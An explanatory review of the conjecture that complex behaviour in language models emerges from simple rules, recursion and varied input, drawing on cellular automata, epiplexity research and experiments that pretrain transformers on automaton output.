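# Whether complex behaviour emerges from simple rules, recursion and varied exposure in language model systems

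## The theory and the parts of a language model it refers to

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and it can then write stories, solve mathematics problems and produce working software, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. One conjecture about their origin is that a system that follows simple rules begins to behave in new ways once it has enough recursion depth, freedom to form its own internal representations, and varied input. Recursion depth is the number of times a process runs on its own output. An internal representation is a pattern inside a network that stands for something, such as the position of a piece on a board, and that the network uses in its computation. Varied input means many different tasks or texts, some of them very different from each other.

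The claim can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that each ingredient helps, so that more of it produces more new behaviour when everything else is held fixed. A stronger reading is that each ingredient is necessary, so that the new behaviour disappears without it. The strongest is that the ingredients are jointly sufficient, so that any simple-rule system with all of them will develop the new behaviour.

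Most experiments test only the mild reading. If a researcher trains one model on ten tasks and another on a thousand, and the thousand-task model is better at unfamiliar problems, the result shows that variety helps. It doesn't show that variety is necessary, because something else, such as a bigger network, might make up for its absence. Sufficiency is the strongest claim and the hardest to test, because after any failure a defender can reply that the recursion was not deep enough. The claim is testable only if someone states beforehand how much is enough.

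### Roots in physics and cellular automata

The conjecture has several sources and no single author. One source is "More is Different", a 1972 article in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could directly infer from the laws for a few particles. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take "different" to mean that describing the whole requires new variables and large-scale rules. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Anderson's article also inspired Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, to define emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative growth.

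The theory also has roots in the study of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at the same time by the same local rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cellular Automata* credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted a system that could copy itself and designed one whose cells had 29 possible states. John Conway's Game of Life (1970) used only two states, and in the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied single rows of two-state cells.

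Researchers applied this idea to thinking machines early on. Hillis (1988), a computer designer, described the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would spontaneously begin to think, as water molecules form whirlpools, and called it a seductive idea. Wolfram went further in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), arguing that human-like thinking doesn't require more complicated underlying rules. He had observed that the threshold for complex behaviour in automata and similar systems is very low, and that more complicated rules add no perceptible complexity past it. A newer, related conjecture, that intelligence may need only exposure to complexity, belongs with the experiments that train language models on automata.

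### One automaton by hand

In an elementary cellular automaton each cell is live (1) or dead (0), and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2 to the power of 8, or 256, rules. This is Rule 54:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
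| Next value of centre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00110110, is 54 in binary. Under this rule, a dead cell comes alive if it has at least one live neighbour, and a live cell stays alive only if both its neighbours are dead. *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54* (Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh, 2014) compares this to an excitable medium, in which excitation spreads to resting neighbours while excited neighbours suppress each other.

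Start with one live cell in a dead row. The dead cell on its left has the pattern 001 and comes alive. The live cell itself has the pattern 010 and survives, and the dead cell on its right, with 100, comes alive too. That gives 111. On the next step all three of those cells have a live neighbour and die, while the two dead cells just outside them come alive, which gives 10001. Two more steps by the same table complete this picture:

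```
    1
   111
  10001
 1110111
100010001
```

The pattern is pretty but entirely predictable. Weisstein's *Rule 54* gives a formula for every row. Read as a binary number, row n equals (4^(n+2) − 1)/15 when n is even and 7(4^(n+1) − 1)/15 when n is odd, counting the starting row as row 0. Anyone can therefore calculate the millionth row without calculating the earlier ones.

The same eight-entry table behaves quite differently when the starting row is random. Martínez and colleagues ran it on 1,000 cells for 500 steps, with half the cells live at the start, and classed the resulting dynamics as complex. The rule supports small structures, which they call gliders, against a repeating background. Some move one cell per step to the left or right, some stand still, and one compound structure, a glider gun, emits gliders. The two cases could use the same rule and number of steps and differ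 only in the input.

Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted the behaviour of cellular automata into four classes, based on how they develop from random starting states. The example rules below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Class | Typical behaviour | What a forecast of a distant cell requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cells settle on one value | Nothing about the start, in almost all cases | Rules 250, 254 |
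| 2 | Simple structures that stay fixed or repeat | The starting values of a limited region | Rules 4, 108 |
| 3 | Apparent randomness | The starting values of an ever-growing region | Rules 30, 90 |
| 4 | Local structures that move and interact | Apparently a full simulation | Rules 54, 110 |

The boundaries between the classes are not sharp. Wolfram at first classified rules only by how their pictures looked, and in 1984 he still placed every elementary rule in classes 1 to 3. Class 4 attracts the most interest because Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Weisstein lists the universality of Rule 54 only as a conjecture.

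Cellular automata cast doubt on the claim that a simple rule, long repetition and a varied start are enough to produce complex behaviour. All 256 elementary rules are equally short and can run indefinitely from equally random starts, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only six of them as complex. Changing any single entry in Rule 110's table produces a rule outside class 4. The rule therefore also has to be the right one. An automaton cannot learn, but a language model might find the right rule by learning.

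### How a language model works

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, each layer does two things.

The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at each position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and adds the result to the token's vector. Suppose the token is "it" in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase, where "trophy" scores 2, "suitcase" scores 0 and the other tokens can be ignored. The usual conversion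 raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives "trophy" a weight of about 0.88 and "suitcase" about 0.12. Most of the information added to the vector for "it" therefore comes from "trophy".

After attention, a set of artificial neurons processes each position separately. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, describes a neuron as multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results, and passing the sum through a threshold-like function. Havlík points out that without this function, any number of layers of neurons could compute no more than a single layer.

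After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which start as random numbers. The model reads real text and assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. Its error, or loss, is −log p, which is about 4.6 if p was 0.01 and 0.69 if p was 0.5. Backpropagation calculates the slope for each weight, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in that weight. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

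### What could count as the simple rules

Three parts of a language model could be the theory's simple rules: the arithmetic inside a layer, the training step, and the loop that predicts a token, appends it and starts again. A programmer can write down each of them briefly. CSET argues that people design only the network's very simple structure and its training algorithm, and that every ability it acquires is emergent, meaning hard to foresee from the parts.

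Rule 54 fits into eight bits, but a trained network with 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 2.8 trillion. If "rule" means whatever turns the current text into the next token, the rule includes all of those weights and is not simple. The conjecture makes sense only if the simple rules are the design and the training procedure, and these produce the complicated weights.

Simple rules do not produce complex behaviour in language models alone. Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" emergence to describe how complex order arises from simple parts with simple interactions in physics and chemistry. They use "knowledge-in" for systems that learn, where much of the order comes from a complex environment, and they place language models firmly in this group. The more of the world's structure human writing already contains, the less there is left for simple rules to explain. Varied input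 may set a simple process going, or it may be the source of the complexity, and we cannot distinguish these roles through ordinary training on human text.

### Four places where recursion can occur

"Recursion" covers several processes in language models, and a given depth means something different in each.

Recursion can occur inside the network. An ordinary transformer sends its vectors through a stack of layers once, and every layer has its own weights, so strictly speaking no rule repeats. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. A block of four layers that runs eight times performs 32 layers' worth of computation with the weights of four. Each round passes its full set of vectors to the next, and people can't read those vectors directly.

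When a model writes out its reasoning, the recursion takes place in the text, because the model uses what it wrote in earlier steps to write each new one. To add 478 and 356, for example, it can write that 8 and 6 make 14, note the carried 1, and use that note when it adds the tens. The depth of this recursion is the number of written steps, and only words and symbols pass from one step to the next.

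A self-calling model starts a fresh copy of itself on a subtask and receives only the copy's answer. To search a long archive, it might give each volume to a separate copy, which might split that volume among further copies. Depth is the number of levels of calls. Many papers call this arrangement a "recursive language model", but others use the name for looped models.

Finally, several agents can work on one another's output. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In one round, for example, one agent proposes a proof, another looks for errors, and the first revises the proof. Depth here is the number of rounds. Agents may differ in their instructions, tools or weights, so the repeated process need not be a single rule.

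### What counts as emergence and as new behaviour

Writers on language models use "emergence" in two senses. The first is a sudden gain in ability as weights, data or computation increase. Three-digit addition is a standard example. Krakauer and colleagues quote survey figures in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or result from the choice of metric.

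In the older sense, emergence is large-scale order that has its own simpler description. An engineer, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and velocity without tracking a single molecule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions of elementary automata by grouping neighbouring cells into "supercells" and looking at the row only at intervals. They found coarser descriptions for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, and even some complex automata became predictable at that level. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring the order to grow from a single local rule that repeats until the system settles. An ordinary transformer would fail this test because its attention reaches across the whole text and its layers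 differ from one another.

A sudden gain in performance and large-scale order can occur separately. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last control loop is in place. Adding the loop greatly improves performance without reorganising anything inside the program. Their example of order without a sudden gain is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board with no increase in scale. However, they consider the evidence weak that the transformer relies on this representation.

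Neither sense determines whether a behaviour is new. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, defines emergent properties by their novelty, but by novelty it means only that the parts lack the property. For language models, it is useful to define novel behaviour more strictly, as success that recall of training examples cannot explain. Such novelty has three grades, which arithmetic can illustrate.

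- A new combination of known parts: a model that has learned addition and Roman numerals correctly adds two Roman numerals, though its training text contained no such sum.
- A new internal rule: a network that has seen only finished sums, never an explanation, forms its own procedure for carrying digits and gets longer sums right than any it trained on.
- A result new to the world: a model proves a statement about numbers that nobody had proved before.

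Test scores alone seldom show which grade of novelty a model has reached. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that scores 80% on three-digit addition could be using a procedure, many remembered sums, or both. To show that a combination is new, a researcher has to search the training data, which companies often keep private. To show that a model has formed a new internal rule, a researcher has to test it outside the range of its training examples or look inside the network. A new theorem is easier to confirm, because mathematicians can check the proof and the literature. A model might reach a new theorem without forming a new internal rule, purely by combining known lemmas, so a later grade doesn't imply the earlier ones.

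## How repeating a simple rule creates structure worth learning

### The AlphaZero puzzle

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it the rules and a learning procedure but no human games, and it still reached a superhuman level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where its knowledge came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning procedure is also a short program, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights. These weights hold knowledge that nobody programmed in, about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions.

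Standard information theory seems to rule this out. In Claude Shannon's theory, a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, and the entropy H(X) of a source X is the average information per message. A deterministic function f always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot raise the entropy, and H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). By a related theorem, the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about something else. Suppose X is a blurred photograph of a car and W is the car's number plate. Software can compute a sharper-looking picture Y from X, but Y cannot contain more information about the plate than X did. This is written I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W), where I(X;W) is the information X contains about W.

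Kolmogorov complexity instead measures the information in x as the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints x. It obeys almost the same law, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant, because joining the program for x to the program for f gives a program that prints f(x). By this measure, AlphaZero's weights contain little information beyond the rules, the learning program and the seed of its random number generator, since rerunning the program with that seed would reproduce them. A thousand rows of Rule 54 likewise contain little more than the first row and an eight-bit rule. Neither measure can therefore detect anything that repetition might create.

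### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues accept these theorems but question their assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero, because a short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. The time this search needs grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a player with limited time cannot run it and has to rely on knowledge like AlphaZero's.

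Pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers use to stretch a short secret seed into a long string, show how computation can create apparent randomness. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the string from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any such program, the string contains almost a million bits of unpredictability and practically nothing to learn.

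To separate randomness from structure, they use a two-part code. Imagine sending someone a dataset X by first sending a program P that predicts the data, and then sending whatever the program leaves uncertain. The program costs its own length, |P| bits. The data then cost log 1/P(X) bits, where P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to them, so better predictions make this part shorter. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest expected total:

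P* minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here E means the average over all the datasets that the source could produce. The two parts of this smallest total are the two quantities that Finzi and colleagues define:

Epiplexity: S = |P*|

Time-bounded entropy: H = E[log 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that still looks random to that observer. Both come from the program that minimises the total of its own length and the length of the data encoded with it. Suppose a dataset is a million bits long and only three programs run fast enough for the observer to use. A 100-bit program models every bit as a coin toss, which leaves the data at a million bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A 5,000-bit program contains the main patterns and shortens the data to 600,000 bits, for a total of 605,000.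 A 300,000-bit program contains the rare patterns too, but they shorten the data by only another 10,000 bits, for a total of 890,000. The 5,000-bit program has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000.

Real coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program gives a shorter total than the 100-bit one. A string such as 010101… has very little of either. Both quantities also depend on the observer's time limit T, because a different program may give the shortest total when the limit is higher.

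### Estimating both quantities from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks of different sizes and training lengths. They measure how much a network learned during training rather than counting the bits in its weights, because a huge network trained on only a few examples has billions of weights but has learned very little.

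The network predicts each piece of training data before it trains on it. The sum of its losses, in bits, is therefore the cost of sending all the training data to someone who trains an identical network in step with the sender. Subtract what the same data would cost with the finished network, and the remainder is an estimate of what the network learned:

S ≈ Σ (log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Zᵢ is a piece of training data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished network. S is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. H is the final loss per token on fresh data, multiplied by the number of tokens in the dataset.

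S, the total excess over the final loss, is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. Suppose the loss averages 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token over six successive blocks of 1,000 tokens. The excess is 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits per token, so S is about 11,000 bits. H is 18,000 bits, which is the final loss of 3 bits multiplied by 6,000 tokens. If the data were random, the loss would stay at 8 and S would be zero. For a trivial repeating pattern, the loss might average 0.5 in the first block and zero afterwards, so S would be only 500 bits.

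The area is only a rule of thumb, because each of the two sums is an upper limit on the length of a shortest description, and the difference between two upper limits is not itself a limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method, which *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. A teacher network trains on the real data. A student network generates candidate samples from a random seed that the receiver also has, and the sender selects one for the student to train on, choosing so that the selected samples follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the number of the selected sample, which takes few bits when student and teacher already make similar predictions. The length of the code therefore depends mostly on what the student still has to learn and hardly at all on noise in the data.

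Finzi and colleagues found that the area was typically several times larger than the stricter estimate, though the two correlated well across datasets. Qiu and colleagues point out that the stricter estimate is also imperfect, because it can only grow during training, even if the network forgets some of what it learned early on. Comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

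### Three rules and the same number of steps

Finzi and colleagues used these tools to compare three elementary cellular automata. They first ran each rule for 1,000 steps from random rows of 64 cells, to get past the untypical early behaviour. From the resulting starting rows, they ran the rule for 48 more steps to produce the final rows. They trained transformers with one to nine layers to predict the final row from the starting row without writing out the rows in between. They estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens of final rows.

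Rule 15 gave the transformers almost nothing to learn. Under this rule, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the row is the same except that it has moved 48 places to the right, wrapping around at the edge. The loss fell quickly and levelled off, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.

Under Rule 30 the loss did not fall at all. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum, so each cell was as unpredictable to the transformers as a coin toss, and there was no epiplexity. The cells only looked random, because any computer that ran the 48 steps would get every one right.

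On Rule 54, the transformers' loss kept falling as they received more computation. The rule's time-bounded entropy was moderate and its epiplexity was high. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the rule's gliders. A network that detects a glider in the starting row can predict roughly where it will be 48 steps later without simulating every cell. The loss curve fits this explanation but cannot show that the network represents gliders.

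The three tests differed only in the rule, and only one produced much lasting structure. This agrees with Wolfram's classification, but the result here is based on how much a learner gained rather than on visual judgement. Three hand-picked rules are not enough to show that complex automata in general have high epiplexity.

More repetition can leave less to learn. When Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the result as well as is theoretically possible. In their main experiment, which ran the rule for 48 steps, transformers learned nothing. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a given learner benefits from repetition only up to a point, which depends on the rule.

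### Learning more than the generating program contains

Finzi and colleagues argue that a network which learns to imitate a program may have to contain more than the program itself. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a detective story can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. A reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues, which the author never had to do.

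One experiment tested this idea by hiding part of an automaton's input. A program generated a random row of 32 cells, ran Rule 30 for four steps, and then deleted the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5. A transformer received the rest of that row and had to predict the final row cell by cell.

With one bit hidden, there are two possible starting rows. A predictor can run the rule on both, and the results will agree up to some cell. At that cell the predictor has to guess, which adds one bit to its loss on average, and the correct answer then reveals the real starting row. Each further hidden bit doubles the number of candidates. The transformer's total loss settled at h bits, the same total this strategy would give, and the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. Epiplexity also grew with h. Deleting a few bits hardly lengthens the generating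 program, but it forces the predictor to learn a procedure for recovering them.

A second experiment used Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The program drew a random table of probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The transformer received the table with the entries for some symbols removed, followed by the sequence. The best strategy is to look up the entries that remain and estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols have followed which so far. The transformer's loss matched the theoretical value for this strategy, and the model learned to look up entries before it learned to count. Epiplexity was higher when only some of the entries were missing than when all or none were.

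The generating program never counts, so the counting procedure is a new internal rule, the second of the three grades of novelty. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the procedure from the loss without examining the network's internals. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much larger the best predictor can be than the generating program, but they have not proved it. They also did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games, so their explanation of AlphaZero, that the computation itself produced the information in the weights, is an inference from these smaller cases.

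### Whether learnable structure is useful

Epiplexity counts bits of structure regardless of their use. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with chess games written in two orders. One order put the moves before the final board, so a model could work out the board by following the moves. The other put the board first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which side was ahead than those trained on the moves-first order, but the two groups were equally good at chess puzzles.

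In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), two of whom were on the original team, called the link between epiplexity and performance on unfamiliar tasks "largely untested". They trained a separate model with 124 million weights on each of five kinds of text, including computer code, medical papers and Wikipedia. The correlation between epiplexity and the average score on seven tests was 0.88, but this rests on only five data points. They then used expected gains in epiplexity to choose the training text for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its average score was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for an established selection method and 42.2% for no selection.

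Another of their experiments comes closer to the conjecture because a model learns from another model's output. One copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned to write text with high epiplexity for another copy to train on. The learner's average on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7 points. Text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the average to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on training the writer for high epiplexity. The procedure did depend on what the models had already learned from human writing, since it brought essentially no improvement when both copies started from random weights.

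*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for data generated by small computer programs. Across different sources of programs, higher epiplexity was associated with better prediction of Wikipedia text after later training (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error), while the final loss on the program data was not predictive. Epiplexity ranked programs less well within a single search. In two of three searches, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better results.

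### Complexity from simple parts and complexity from data

The automata and AlphaZero start from almost nothing, whereas a language model starts from an enormous amount of human writing. Krakauer and colleagues think this difference undermines most claims of emergence in language models. In their terms, physics and chemistry show "knowledge-out" emergence and language models are "knowledge-in" systems.

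Quartz is their example of knowledge-out. Its special electrical properties arise when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure. The atoms are interchangeable, and nobody designed, trained or selected them for this result. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts every weight individually towards a target, using data already full of facts and rules. Good performance then shows that the training worked, but tells us little about whether the network has organised itself in a new way. In the extreme case, if text described the world completely, a model could match it detail by detail and would never need a simpler internal representation.

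They don't claim that knowledge-in systems can never show emergence. Evolution shaped the habits of individual birds, yet a flock avoids obstacles as a unit, and a few variables describe its motion. But a claim of this kind has to identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale order, and for a language model that means looking inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. This was their assessment in September 2025:

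| Condition | What it requires | Evidence in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding generic parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | One candidate: a language model whose loss dropped as it acquired an internal syntactic structure |
| Criticality | A rapid change, like a phase transition, brings a new organisation | Jumps in test scores, which may depend on the metric and don't reveal any reorganisation |
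| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed internal representation | The Othello model's board, though another study describes it as a "bag of heuristics" |
| Novel bases | The system discovers a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Little known for language models; the better examples include networks that process images |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task solve different tasks | Some, such as forecasting numerical systems after training on text; several other claimed abilities proved fragile |

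The objection is convincing against the simplest argument for the conjecture, which is that ordinary language models get their abilities from simple rules and repetition. Those abilities have an obvious alternative source in human writing. The objection is much weaker against the Rule 54 experiment. The automaton is clearly a knowledge-out system, with identical cells, one local rule and no environment to learn from. The transformer trained on it is a knowledge-in system, but the complexity it learns came from repetition. AlphaZero falls in between, because it generated its own data from simple rules but its designers trained it to win.

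Researchers also disagree about what emergence means. Krakauer and colleagues look for a simpler description of the whole, such as describing water by its pressure and velocity. Finzi and colleagues compare two observers, one with much more computing time than the other, who need equally long programs to predict a single step of a rule. They call the system emergent if the observer with less time needs a longer program than the other to predict many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets bigger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and their evidence that any system does comes from looped and ordinary models trained on Rule 54.

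Gliders can satisfy both views. A list of gliders and their collisions is longer than the eight-bit rule, but it involves far fewer objects than there are cells and saves a great deal of computation. A large collection of unrelated shortcuts would raise epiplexity just as much, but Krakauer and colleagues would not count it as emergence. High epiplexity is therefore not enough to show that a network has found a simpler order.

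Epiplexity does not show where the structure came from. Finzi and colleagues compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, with more than 99% of the information in the images looking random. We would expect text to score highest if Krakauer and colleagues are right that human writing already contains much of what language models appear to discover.

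## Language models trained on data from simple rules

Several research groups have trained language models on the output of cellular automata and other short programs. Unlike human writing, this output contains no facts about the world and no human reasoning. The groups then tested whether the models were better at other tasks, such as puzzles, chess or language.

### One automaton per model

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained copies of GPT-2 on elementary cellular automata, one copy per rule. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row and cut out windows 100 cells wide and 60 steps long. Each model received the rows as lists of 0s and 1s and learned to predict the next row or, in some runs, the row five steps ahead. Each round of training started from a new random row, so memorising earlier rows helped little.

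The researchers then froze the inner layers of each network, keeping the weights learned from the automaton, and trained only a new input layer and a new output layer for each test. The input layer turns a picture or a chess move into vectors, and the output layer turns the final vectors into an answer. In the puzzles, the model had to predict the next picture in a sequence. In an easy puzzle, squares changed colour in a fixed order, while in a hard one, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. In the chess test, the model had to predict the next move in games between strong human players.

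Models trained on more complex automata generally did better. Zhang and colleagues measured complexity by counting the distinct substrings in an automaton's output (Lempel-Ziv complexity), which gives a low value for repetitive data. Complexity's correlation with performance was 0.73 on the easy puzzle, 0.39 on the hard one and 0.44 in chess. Models trained on Wolfram's classes 3 and 4 did better on average than those trained on classes 1 and 2, and class 4 was clearly the best for chess, but some chaotic class 3 rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the hard puzzle and in chess. They concluded that the best training data lie at the "edge of chaos", where a system is hard to predict but still has patterns.

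The puzzle scores measure how fast a model learned, because nearly all the models solved the puzzles in the end. The score is 1 divided by the number of training rounds needed to reach 80% accuracy, so a model that needs 50 rounds scores 0.02. The chess score measures accuracy. Training on the automaton gave the network a useful way of processing sequences, but its knowledge of chess came from the human games used to train its input and output layers.

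Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chaotic rules failed because they were too random to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, since the eight-entry table predicts the next row of a chaotic automaton as exactly as that of any other. The models may not have learned the table. Those trained on complex rules paid more attention to the previous ten rows (a correlation of 0.66), although only the current row matters. Zhang and colleagues think that these models learned a more elaborate procedure than the rule itself, and that this procedure helped with other tasks. Attention weights are weak evidence for that, because a model can attend to a row without its answer depending on it. A control experiment is more informative, and shows that the way the rows develop over time matters. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows, which left each row as complex as before, the models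 learned the easy puzzle much more slowly.

They conjecture from these results that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". The experiment supports a much weaker claim, that complex data help more than simple data when the network stays the same. It doesn't support "only", because every model also needed training examples of the new task.

### A new automaton for every sequence

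A model that sees only one rule can store it in its weights. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, prevented this by using a different rule for every training sequence. They wanted to know whether automata could prepare a model to learn language. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A program creates a tiny neural network with random weights, which serves as the rule of a neural cellular automaton. It reads the values of a cell and its eight neighbours and gives the cell's next value. Nobody trains this network.
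2. The program fills a 12 × 12 grid with random values from 0 to 9 and applies the rule again and again.
3. It compresses the result with gzip, a common file-compression program, and keeps the sequence only if the compressed version is more than half the original size. This removes rules that soon freeze or repeat.
4. It turns each 2 × 2 block of cells into a token, which makes 36 tokens per grid, and writes the grids one after another.
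5. A transformer learns to predict the next token on 164 million tokens of such sequences.
6. The researchers replace the model's input and output layers, keep all its other weights, and train the whole model on ordinary text.

This section uses "warm-up" for the first phase of training, which researchers call "pre-pretraining". During the warm-up, each sequence follows a different rule, and the model isn't given the rule. To predict a grid, it has to work out from the earlier grids how cells change. This is in-context learning, which means inferring a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights.

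The table shows results for models with 1.6 billion weights. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 15 equally likely tokens. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and BigBench-Lite is a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Where a model has several attempts at a problem, the problem counts as solved if at least one answer is correct.

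| Test | No warm-up | Automata | Web text as warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.69 |
| Perplexity on code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Perplexity on mathematical web pages | 8.11 | 7.70 | 8.14 |
| GSM8K, 1 attempt | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K, 32 attempts | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval, 1 attempt | 6.8% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| BigBench-Lite, 1 attempt | 15.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
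| BigBench-Lite, 4 attempts | 25.9% | 36.5% | 29.7% |

The warm-up lowered perplexity by 4 to 6%. On one collection of educational web pages, the improvement grew from 4% to 6% when Lee and colleagues enlarged the model from 1.6 to 3 billion weights and increased the training text accordingly. The larger model also reached the final perplexity of a model without a warm-up 1.6 times as fast. Reasoning improved much less evenly. On GSM8K the improvement was statistically significant but only 1.3 percentage points with 32 attempts. On BigBench-Lite the model became much more likely to find a correct answer in four attempts, but no more likely to find one in a single attempt.

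Lee and colleagues trained one model on 164 million tokens of automata and others on 1.6 billion tokens of text before the main training. The automata model still ended with about 5% lower perplexity than the others, the result that surprised them most. They argue that a model which starts on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, while automata offer no such shortcuts. They also cite the work on epiplexity as a reason to expect useful structure in the output of simple rules.

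To find out where the benefit was stored, the researchers reset parts of the network to random values between the two training phases. Resetting the attention weights did the most damage. Resetting the layers of neurons improved results on web text and made little difference on code. They also searched for induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and pick out the token that followed it. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head points to "B". Models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads with this pattern as untrained models. Training on text also produces induction heads, so training on automata may only produce them earlier.

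### How complex the data should be

Both studies found that the data can be too simple, but they did not find one best level of complexity. Lee and colleagues sorted their automata by how far gzip could compress them. For web text, the best automata were the most complex, which compressed to more than 50% of their original size. For code, the best compressed to 30–40%. Web text is also more complex than code by this measure, compressing to 60–70% of its size compared with 32% for code. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing automata about as complex as the data the model will learn later. This is plausible, but they compared levels of complexity on only two kinds of target data.

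The number of values a cell can take also mattered. Automata with ten or fifteen values stopped helping after a certain amount of training, while those with two kept helping as the researchers added more data. More values normally make the output more complex, so complexity alone doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling finds useful rules more consistently when the set of possible rules is smaller.

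Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found a similar upper limit in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained small models on one-dimensional automata and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Automata with 16 possible cell values lowered the loss on language. Noisier automata with 256 values gave an early advantage, but it had disappeared by 220 million tokens of text training.

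Compression is a crude way to look for the best level of complexity. Lee and colleagues' filter has no upper limit, so even a sequence of coin tosses would pass it. Epiplexity would be a better measure.

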